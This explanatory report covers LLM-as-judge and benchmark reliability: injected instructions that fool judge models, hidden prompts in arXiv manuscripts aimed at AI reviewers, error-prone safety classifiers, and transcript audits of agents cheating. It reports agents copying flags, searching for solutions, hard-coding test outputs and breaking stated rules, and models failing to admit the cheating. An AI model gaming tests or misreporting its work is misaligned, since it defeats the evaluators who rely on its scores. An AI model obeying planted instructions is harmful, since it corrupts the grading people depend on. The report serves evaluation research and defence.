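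Of the ten judges, JudgeLM-13B, which was trained for judging, was fooled least often, at 62%. GPT-4o had the smallest average rise. As a group, models trained as judges did no better than general ones, and reasoning ability did not protect a judge either. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B was fooled 92% of the time.

### Why no defence came out best

Li, Xu and colleagues compared eight defences on translation, where attacks succeeded about 60% of the time with no defence. The table shows five of them.

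| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Usefulness kept | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into different tokens | 17% | 30% | Almost none |
| Blocking answers with improbable passages | 22% | 40% | Several extra calculations per answer |
| Asking a model whether the answer is an attack | 27% | 67% | One more model call per answer |
| Marking where the answer begins and ends | 61% | 93% | Almost none |
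| Telling the judge to ignore instructions in the answer | 62% | 93% | Almost none |

For the two defences that block answers, "usefulness" is the share of harmless answers they let through. For the others, it reflects how well they preserve the judge's normal scores. The defences that stopped attacks also disrupted honest grading, and those that didn't disrupt it stopped almost no attacks.

Li, Xu and colleagues rank the model-based detector first because it has the lowest average of the two harms, (27.3 + 33.3)/2 ≈ 30. But the detector would reject a third of honest answers, which few evaluators could accept, and its results varied widely between language pairs. Marking the answer's boundaries comes second at 34, even though it stops no attacks, because the formula weights security and usefulness equally. WebArena's designers left such markers out of their judge's prompt, and these results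 suggest that adding them would have helped little. The attackers in these tests did not know which defence they faced, so an attacker who did could probably do better.

The team also attacked PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud, through its public interface. Standard attacks barely changed the score. The team then used the returned scores to refine a flawed answer and added long, irrelevant text to it. The overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10 depending on the length of the added text. On the more expensive version of the service, it dropped to 1 at some lengths and reached 8 at another. These results come from a single example, so they show that irrelevant text can greatly change the score of an otherwise unchanged flawed answer, but not how often an attacker would succeed.

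### Smaller studies of injection

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of up to 73.8% for instructions hidden in answers. For the older GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the range was 25% to 46%. Each judge had 200 trials across four tasks, so each rate has a margin of error of six or seven points. The gap of about three points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus is too small to rank them. One of the five judges had only 3 billion parameters, and such small models are a poor guide to the ones evaluators now use.

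Models can differ widely in how often they follow planted instructions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested this by having models draft compliance documents from source material that contained such instructions. The instructions worked 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. Direct orders to drop the task never worked on Claude Sonnet 5, while attempts to plant false information always worked on GPT-4o. Judging is a different task, so a judge still needs its own test, but even a 10.7% rate would be far too high for a judge that a competitor has reason to attack.

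### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Some authors have already tried to manipulate AI systems used in peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that in July 2025, 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv contained hidden text addressed to AI systems that might review them. Some asked only for a positive review, and others included a detailed framework for one. The 18 were found by keyword search, which would have missed cases worded differently.

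The article rejects the defence that the text was a trap for reviewers who improperly relied on AI, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors and a trap would work without requesting praise. Authors can also test their instructions beforehand. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) studies attackers who try an instruction on a substitute AI reviewer, read the resulting review and revise the instruction until the rating is high enough.

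Conference organisers have since used the same technique against reviewers. In 2026, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, let reviewers work under one of two policies, one of which banned language models. The organisers hid instructions in every submitted paper and looked for their effects in the reviews. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) announced that the conference had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers connected with them had broken rules they had agreed to. The papers' authors were not accused of hiding anything in them. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the critic Atito called the method a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said that researchers had overwhelmingly supported it.

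The ICML operation is also evidence that judge models may follow instructions hidden in a document, since it caught hundreds of reviewers only because their models did so. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI without being caught. Getting a model to leave a trace in a review is also easier than getting it to raise a paper's score.

### A minimum test before use

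*HandsOnAid* (2026), a first-aid study, shows that such a test can be small. It mixed 45 control answers with the real ones that four judges were scoring: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. The controls included the reference answer, an answer that only said to call the emergency services, one that sounded clear but was unhelpful, and six with a deliberately dangerous instruction to the patient. All four judges scored all 45 in the expected range and caught all six dangerous answers.

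Catching all six dangerous answers is some evidence that the judges avoid gross errors, but a judge that missed 39% of such answers would still catch all six about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The judges passed the controls but were not precise on real answers, where any two of them gave exactly the same score only 53% to 64% of the time.

A minimum set for any judge would contain five groups, all built on questions from the evaluation itself:

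| Group | Contents | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Reference answers and rewordings of them | Accept |
| Ordinary wrong answers | Plausible mistakes by real models | Reject |
| Empty answers | Blanks, punctuation, and the first sentences of real solutions | Reject |
| Fixed answers | An irrelevant text, a bare claim to be correct, and a text laid out like the judge's prompt | Reject |
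| Answers with instructions | Wrong answers with an instruction added, and right answers that happen to quote one | Reject the wrong ones, accept the right ones |

The right answers that quote an instruction show whether a defence also blocks honest work. If the judge rejects all of about 300 wrong answers in each of the last three groups, the evaluator can rule out a false-positive rate above 1% in each group, since a judge with a 1% rate would reject all 300 only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result holds only for the kinds of trick in the set. The evaluator should also repeat the test after any change to the judge model or its prompt, because a new template altered the results substantially in RobustJudge.

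### When the scores stop being usable

Gupta and Joshi give a formula that links a judge's errors to the score it produces. If t is the true success rate, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

reported score = f + (1 − f − m) × t.

When f and m add up to 1, the last term is zero and the score no longer depends on ability. This happens for any model that submits empty answers to a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 95% of empty ones.

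Scores become misleading well before that. If a judge accepts every right answer (m = 0) and a model submits a trick answer whenever it can't solve the task, the model's score is too high by f × (1 − t). The table applies this formula to false-positive rates from the tests above.

| False-positive rate on the trick | Reported score if the true score is 60% | Reported score if the true score is 20% |
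|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (Qwen3.8-27B, worst case) | 60.6% | 21.2% |
| 14.6% (GPT-4o, average) | 65.8% | 31.7% |
| 53.6% (GPT-4o, worst case) | 81.4% | 62.9% |
| 80.6% (Llama 3 70B, average) | 92.2% | 84.5% |

The acceptable false-positive rate depends on the smallest difference the evaluator cares about. To keep the error in a model's score below d, the rate must stay below d/(1 − t), where t is the model's true score. If a two-point gap between models matters and true scores are around 60%, the limit is 0.02/0.40 = 5%. On a harder benchmark with true scores around 20%, it is 2.5%, because there are more wrong answers that the judge could accept. A judge that accepts none of the 300 trick answers probably has a false-positive rate below 1%, which keeps the error under one point on any benchmark.

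These limits apply to testing a finished model. In training, a low rate offers less protection because the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which a model still reached 72% on a maths test after researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, compared with 76% without the reversals. In another, the grader wrongly rewarded any answer containing a particular word, and the model's true success rate ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

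## Testing the judges used in safety evaluations and correcting their scores

A safety judge reads a request and a model's output and decides whether the output is harmful. Evaluators use these judges mainly to score jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. A jailbreak's attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which it works.

For a safety judge, sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs it passes. A false alarm makes the tested model look less safe and an attack on it look stronger, while a miss makes the model look safer. A researcher who publishes a new attack therefore benefits from false alarms, and a developer preparing a release benefits from misses.

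Both errors also depend on what counts as harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a partly successful jailbreak as a success, but another evaluator might not. Some requests in published tests are not harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test OpenAI's rules on political activity and found only one that clearly broke them. An evaluator can write a definition of harm into the judge's prompt, but the judge may not apply it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the definition differed from their default standard of safety.

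### A harmful answer told as a story

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing style affects safety judges. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 human-labelled outputs, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story without changing its content. New human labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the judges' verdicts should have stayed the same.

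| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the 100 original outputs but only 39 of the stories, although 50 were harmful in both sets. A model that tends to answer with stories would therefore look safer than it is. Each percentage is calculated from only 50 outputs, so the 24-point rise in misses represents 12 outputs. The other styles had less effect, and bullet points slightly improved all four judges. Deliberate tampering caused far more errors. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the originals, missed every harmful output once the team added refusals before and after it.

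A judge's average error rate can hide differences between subject areas and between tested models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their own judge against human labels and broke down its error rates by both.

### Judges close to chance on attack outputs

Distribution shift occurs when the outputs a judge scores differ from those it was checked on, for example in writing style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026) examines three kinds. Attack shift arises because jailbreaks can produce garbled or unusual text, and model shift because each model has its own way of writing. Data shift arises because some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence.

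The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The StrongREJECT judge screened the outputs, and people rated 6,642 of those it flagged on a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Outputs rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, even if their instructions would not have worked. Only 1,437 of the rated outputs (22%) met this standard. The paper's text swaps the percentages, giving 78% as the harmful share, but its counts support 22%.

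Four other judges then classified a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives both 53% and 57% as their average accuracy. Accuracy also varied with the model under attack. On responses to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

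Making a judge stricter or more lenient would not have helped much. One of the judges, JailJudge, gave a harmful Llama output a higher score than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time.

These figures are much worse than the judges' usual agreement with people, largely because of how the researchers chose the outputs. They had people label only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out the many refusals that any judge would recognise. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 outputs, and 900 are obvious refusals. A judge that gets all the refusals right and 55 of the other 100 has an accuracy of 95.5%, but it does little better than guessing on the outputs that decide whether the attack worked. The labels are enough to calculate how often StrongREJECT's flags were right, but not its sensitivity or specificity, because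 nobody labelled the outputs it passed.

Combining several judges offers little protection, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Among four judges, the accuracy of one fell to as low as 17% on outputs that the other three all got wrong. It would have stayed above 50% if their errors had been unrelated.

The researchers released two datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests whose outputs the judges classified most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the requests and measured accuracy on the same data. ReliableBench also leaves out the harms that are hardest to recognise, so a good result on it reveals little about those harms. JudgeStressTest contains 971 outputs that at most one of the four judges classified correctly, and is useful for testing a new judge. Promptfoo's *LLM Judge Coin Flip*, a catalogue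 entry on the study, claims no independent reproduction.

### Attacks that succeed through the judge's errors

The Best-of-N attack makes many slightly altered attempts at the same request, up to 10,000 in this study, and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the outputs, so each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge's errors are independent, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the probability of at least one false success in K attempts as 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ, where f is the false-alarm rate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the probability is 10% after 100 attempts and over 99.99% after 10,000. The real probability would be lower because errors on similar outputs tend to occur together, but even a very accurate judge is unsafe to use this way.

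In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest judge-reported success rate of all the attacks. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that were actually harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is harmful. However, more flags add little if the judge consistently wrongly flags answers to a particular request. Having a person read the flagged outputs is safer.

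Even when every verdict is right, attacks can also be hard to compare if some get more attempts than others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another, although the first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. The paper also reports a test that sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with no jailbreak. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that an earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks.

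### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

A judge's prompt sometimes explains why the evaluation is taking place. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the verdict. Three judge models classified each of 1,520 responses under four conditions, making 18,240 judgements. The responses included good answers, subtly harmful or flawed ones, refusals, and openly harmful ones. The baseline prompt gave no context. Each of the other three prompts added one consequence: low scores would lead to the evaluated model's retraining, low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

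On the two safety datasets, each judge flagged fewer responses on average under all three warnings, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. The largest drop was 9.8 points, when the share of subtly harmful responses flagged by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 33.1% to 23.3% after it read about the release.

The effect is less consistent than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They report that 58 of 72 comparisons were lenient, but this includes comparisons with no change. Their tables show 46 drops, 10 ties and 16 rises. HarmBench had 30 of the drops and only 3 of the rises, while WildGuard, the other safety dataset, had 16 drops and 13 rises. Some drops were improvements, because the judges raised fewer false alarms on good answers.

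The experiment doesn't show that the consequences caused the leniency. All three warnings also mentioned an evaluation, and no condition mentioned an evaluation without consequences. A promise of release had about the same effect as a threat of shutdown, so any mention of an important evaluation might have been enough to cause it.

A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no reference to the consequences in 4,560 judgements. The keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should appear occasionally in discussions of harmful requests, so the search may have been faulty. In any case, evaluators can avoid the problem by leaving the purpose of the evaluation out of the judge's prompt.

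### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra can correct the overall rate, though not the individual verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true share of harmful outputs, S the sensitivity and C the specificity. The judge flags a share 1 − C of the harmless outputs and misses a share 1 − S of the harmful ones, so Gupta and Joshi's formula for a judge's reported score gives an observed rate of

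p = (1 − C) + (S + C − 1) × θ.

Solving this for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + C − 1) / (S + C − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10/0.70, or 14.3%, which is less than half the observed 30%. The expected counts show why:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
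| Flagged | 129 | 171 | 300 |
| Passed | 14 | 686 | 700 |
| Total | 143 | 857 | 1,000 |

More than half of the flags are false alarms because harmless outputs are so much more common.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* instead corrects the observed rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful. Here precision is 129/300, or 43%, so the corrected rate is 0.30 × 0.43, or 12.9%. This rate is lower than 14.3% because the method removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the 14 harmful outputs that the judge missed. The method is a reasonable way to check an attack's claimed successes, but it makes a model look slightly too safe. Precision also changes with the share of harmful outputs, so a figure measured on one attack may not apply to another even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

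Suppose a new attack produces odd text that the judge often misclassifies as compliance. The next table changes only the specificity and keeps the 300 flags and the sensitivity of 0.90.

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25.0% |
| 0.80 | 14.3% |
| 0.75 | 7.7% |
| 0.70 | 0% |
| 0.65 | −9.1% |

At a specificity of 0.70, the judge would flag 300 of 1,000 harmless outputs, so the attack may never have worked. An evaluator who still used the old specificity of 0.80 would report a success rate of 14.3%. A true success rate can't be negative, so a clearly negative corrected rate usually means that the error rates were measured on a different kind of output.

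### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The observed rate of 30% has a margin of error of only 2.8 points with 1,000 outputs, but that margin ignores the judge's errors. The corrected rate is less certain because the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give its variance as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × C(1 − C)/m₀ + θ² × S(1 − S)/m₁] / (S + C − 1)²,

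where n is the number of outputs the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs that people labelled.

If people label 200 random outputs in the example, about 171 will be harmless and 29 harmful. The 95% margin of error is 8.7 points, which gives a range of about 6% to 23% for the true rate. Having the judge score a million outputs instead of 1,000 would only reduce the margin to 7.7 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, which is measured on harmless outputs, so extra labels help most there.

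In this example, the evaluator would do better to use the human labels alone. If people label 14.3% of the same 200 random outputs as harmful, the margin of error is only 4.8 points. Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate, assuming that it can score unlimited outputs. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are harmful. If both are 95%, the judge helps only when the true rate of harmful outputs is between about 6% and 94%, and a well-protected model's rate may be below 6%.

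The team also tested how well seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, predicted which chatbot answers people preferred. None was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone, though the older GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Evaluators can also combine human labels with a judge's verdicts without estimating the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) discusses several such methods, including prediction-powered inference. This method starts with the rate of harmful outputs that people found in a random sample, then adjusts it using the difference between the judge's flag rates on all outputs and on the sample. Suppose people find 15% of the 200 outputs harmful, and the judge flags 33% of the sample but 30% of all outputs. The sample probably contains slightly too many harmful outputs. With a weight of 0.41, which suits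 a judge of this quality, the estimate is 15% + 0.41 × (30% − 33%), or 13.8%.

The weight shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge does little harm. Here, a good judge reduces the margin only modestly, from 4.8 points to about 4.1 at best.

### Error rates from the wrong outputs

A correction can make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between the models. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, two systems each produce harmful outputs 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Its measured rates of harmful output are 46% for system A and 60% for system B. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on A's outputs, but 0.90 and 0.70 on B's. Correcting B's score with the error rates measured on A would raise it from 60% to 73%, further from the true 50%.

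Lee and colleagues describe their correction as unbiased under distribution shift, by which they mean a change in how common each kind of output is. They assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The experiments with stories and jailbreaks give good reason to doubt that assumption in safety evaluations.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly shared error rates can fail with real models. The test used biology questions with known answers, on which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the results of applying four methods to the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large.

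| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction ranked the wrong model first with high confidence, and its estimate was further off than the raw verdicts. Using separate error rates avoided the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference ranked the right model first, though it overstated the lead by about ten points.

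The judge was especially poor on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09. The correction divides by this sum minus 1, so it magnifies any error in the observed rate about elevenfold. The safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did about as poorly. On a balanced sample, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so an accuracy of 55% means that they add up to 1.10, which is too low for any correction to recover much information from the verdicts.

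Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and stating which outputs the human labels came from. If the error rates clearly differ between models, using the same rates to correct every model's scores is indefensible. If they look similar, a shared correction may still be risky when the models are nearly tied. On mathematics questions, where the true gap was 0.3 points and the differences in error rates were within the noise, the shared correction still produced a gap of 8.9 points in the wrong direction.

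### Checking a model against a safety limit

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a model's rate of harmful outputs is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into the rate at which the judge would flag outputs from a model exactly at the limit, then lowers that threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge. This keeps the chance of approving an unsafe model below a chosen level, such as 5%, if the human-labelled outputs are representative.

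A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 would flag, on average, 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95, or 23.5%, of the outputs from a model at the limit of 5% harmful outputs. If the error rates come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs and the judge scores 10,000 more, allowing for uncertainty lowers the pass mark to about 17.2% flagged. The judge flags 20% of harmless outputs, so even a perfectly safe model would normally fail. If people read 59 random outputs from such a model and found none harmful, they could rule out a harmful rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

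## Reading transcripts to find out whether a flaw was used

A scorer can credit a correct answer from an agent that cheated, because a flag the agent copied is as correct as one it found by solving the task. Auditing the software can show that the agent could have copied the flag, but finding out whether it did requires reading the transcripts.

### Deciding what counts as cheating

The evaluator should define cheating before reading any runs, because borderline behaviour can be common enough to determine the reported cheating rate. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and access to the test files. On the 145 problems with fair tests, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 hard-coded expected outputs in 2.1% of runs. In another 20.7%, it wrote a program that could not solve the whole problem, such as one that handles small inputs correctly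 but returns 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues put these partial solutions in a separate category. An evaluator who counted them as cheating would have reported a rate of 22.8%.

The definition must also state which kinds of help are allowed. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI security company Dreadnode, let agents research general techniques, such as attacks on a type of encryption, but counted searching for the name of the challenge or its competition as cheating.

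The task's instructions should match the definition. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, found that some of its own instructions did not. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the example of CVE-Bench, in which agents attack software with a known vulnerability. The prompt banned looking up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought downloading the software's source code was reasonable. CAISI wrote narrower rules, and such changes to its prompts reduced false alarms from its transcript reviewer.

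### Flagging runs and confirming them

Only passed runs can inflate a score, so an evaluator with limited time should start with those. A random sample of 30 is enough to find common cheating. But if 3.4% of passed runs involve cheating, a sample of 30 will miss it about 35% of the time (0.966³⁰ ≈ 0.35), and the evaluator would need to read 87 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Finding rare cases usually requires a model to read every transcript and people to check what it flags.

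CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes such a system. Three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. They rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and cite the relevant messages by number so a person can find them quickly. CAISI kept cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful case it reported. It advises starting with reviewers that flag too much, since people can discard false alarms but never see the cases a reviewer misses. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs have since built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for reviewing transcripts, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

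Suppose a system passes 400 of 500 tasks. A model flags 60 of the passes as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirm 45. To estimate how much cheating the model missed, the reviewers also read a random 100 of the 340 unflagged passes. They find two more cases, which suggests about seven among the 340. That makes about 52 cheated passes and 348 honest solves, so the evaluator should report a pass rate of 80% and a solve rate of about 70%. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the solve rate could be anywhere from 66% to 71%.

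Asking the tested model whether it cheated is an unreliable substitute for reading the transcript. The UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not reliably admit to attempts to cheat and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

A model's record on other tests is no substitute for reading the transcripts. *CheatBench* (2026) measures how often agents take planted opportunities to cheat. Cheating was common among current agents, but the benchmark's designers warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take those particular opportunities.

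Reading one agent's transcript at a time may also miss cheating by several agents working together. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models made coordinated attacks on Hugging Face and several other victims in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests.

### Dreadnode's audit of 22 models

Kouremetis and colleagues tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions. Contestants often publish solutions to these challenges, and the models had web search. Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the evaluation's own files. The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that any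 of them would result in automatic failure.

This produced 22 × 23 × 3 = 1,518 runs, and the team audited all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript, but it tended to miss cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. Because the average run had about 111, a program also searched every transcript for suspicious patterns. Claude then reviewed the cases where its findings differed from the program's, and a person settled those still unresolved. The analysis excludes 23 runs by Grok 4.20, most of which stopped without attempting the task.

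| | Baseline | Standard instruction | Severe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Passes | 210 (41.5%) | 204 (42.2%) | 185 (36.6%) |
| Honest solves | 132 (26.1%) | 174 (36.0%) | 174 (34.4%) |
| Cheated passes | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

At baseline, 37.1% of passes (78 of 210) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models tried it. Pass rates also hid large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 tasks, but they solved 8, 11 and 15 of them, respectively, without cheating.

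The instructions reduced cheating but did not end it. Eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the severe prompt, and in seven runs a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Runs with improper web searches fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the agent looked for answers in its own environment rose from 15 to 20.

Instructions against cheating may have less effect in other settings. Rogero reproduces results from METR in which a model cheated 80% of the time with no instruction, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only the methods the designer probably intended.

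With one attempt per task, results for individual models are noisy. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four of the 23 tasks by chance. In a shorter blog post, also called *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) says that four models cheated more after an instruction, but the full paper attributes such increases to noise.

The 37.1% figure probably overstates how many passes depended on cheating. A search for the challenge's name counted as cheating even if it found nothing useful, so some of the 78 runs may have solved the task unaided. The baseline prompt also did not forbid searching, so an evaluator who counts only broken rules might classify many of these runs as honest. The study gives no error rate for the audit as a whole, and the judge was one of the 22 models being tested.

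### Why three audits of Cybench disagree

Two earlier audits found much less cheating. NIST reported it in 0.3% of Cybench logs. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Kouremetis and colleagues, found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%).

Part of the gap comes from the denominators. NIST divided by all runs, including failures, while Stein and colleagues divided by successful ones.

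| Audit | Cheated passes as a share of all runs | Cheated passes as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.3% | Not given |
| Stein and colleagues | Not given | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, severe instruction | 2.2% | 5.9% |

On the same basis, Dreadnode's baseline rate is still about 50 times NIST's and 11 times that of Stein and colleagues.

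Differing definitions explain some of the rest. NIST counted a run only if the cheating led directly to the correct answer, and it calls its figure a lower bound. Attempts were much more common. NIST's CAISI found that every model it checked tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, though none succeeded.

The models also differed. CAISI searched old logs from 11 models and confirmed only four cases of cheating, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Both were among the newest and most capable models in the group. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was in both audits and cheated in neither, though it also solved none of Dreadnode's tasks at baseline.

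Dreadnode's agents could access the internet more easily than CAISI's because they had dedicated tools for searching and reading web pages, while CAISI's had to use a command line or Python. In *CTFusion* (2026), an agent solved 12.59% of a different set of hacking challenges without web access and 24.07% with it. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which copied a flag directly. Some of the increase may still have come from legitimate research.

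Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that instructions against cheating may have lowered the rates in earlier evaluations. That does not explain CAISI's result, because CAISI says its Cybench prompt did not tell models to avoid looking up answers. The audits also used different tasks, 40 for CAISI and 23 for Dreadnode, so it is impossible to say how much each cause contributed.

Instructions may help explain why GPT-5.4 tried to cheat at different rates in two studies. It did so in 14.1% of the UK institute's cybersecurity runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Dreadnode's study, it did so on 56.5% of tasks at baseline, 30.4% with the standard instruction and 8.7% with the severe one. The UK tasks have explicit rules, and their rate falls between Dreadnode's two rates with rules. But the studies used different tasks,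 so this may be a coincidence.

### Fixes copied from the past

SWE-bench asks models to fix bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the answer may be in a project's version history or online. One model copied fixes from this history. *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a technical review of that model, attributes the copying to outdated software images that still contained later versions of the code. When the developer reran the test in the official environment, the score fell from 81.4% (407 solved tasks) to 76.2% (381).

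A sudden jump on one benchmark is a good reason to read transcripts. During training, a model from the AI developer Poolside gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro in a weekend and reached about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that its scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. They traced the gain to version history left in the tasks.

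Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, did a larger audit in June 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and the full transcript but not whether the run had passed, so a pass could not make it more likely to flag the run. CAISI, by contrast, gave its reviewers the score because they had struggled to tell whether a model had succeeded. Withholding the score suits the narrower question of whether the agent retrieved the fix, since an evaluator can add the scores afterwards.

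The auditor concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of all runs, the model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it took the fix from the version history. Jain does not report how often people agreed with the auditor.

Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. When Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 dropped from 9th to last among 18 combinations of model and setting.

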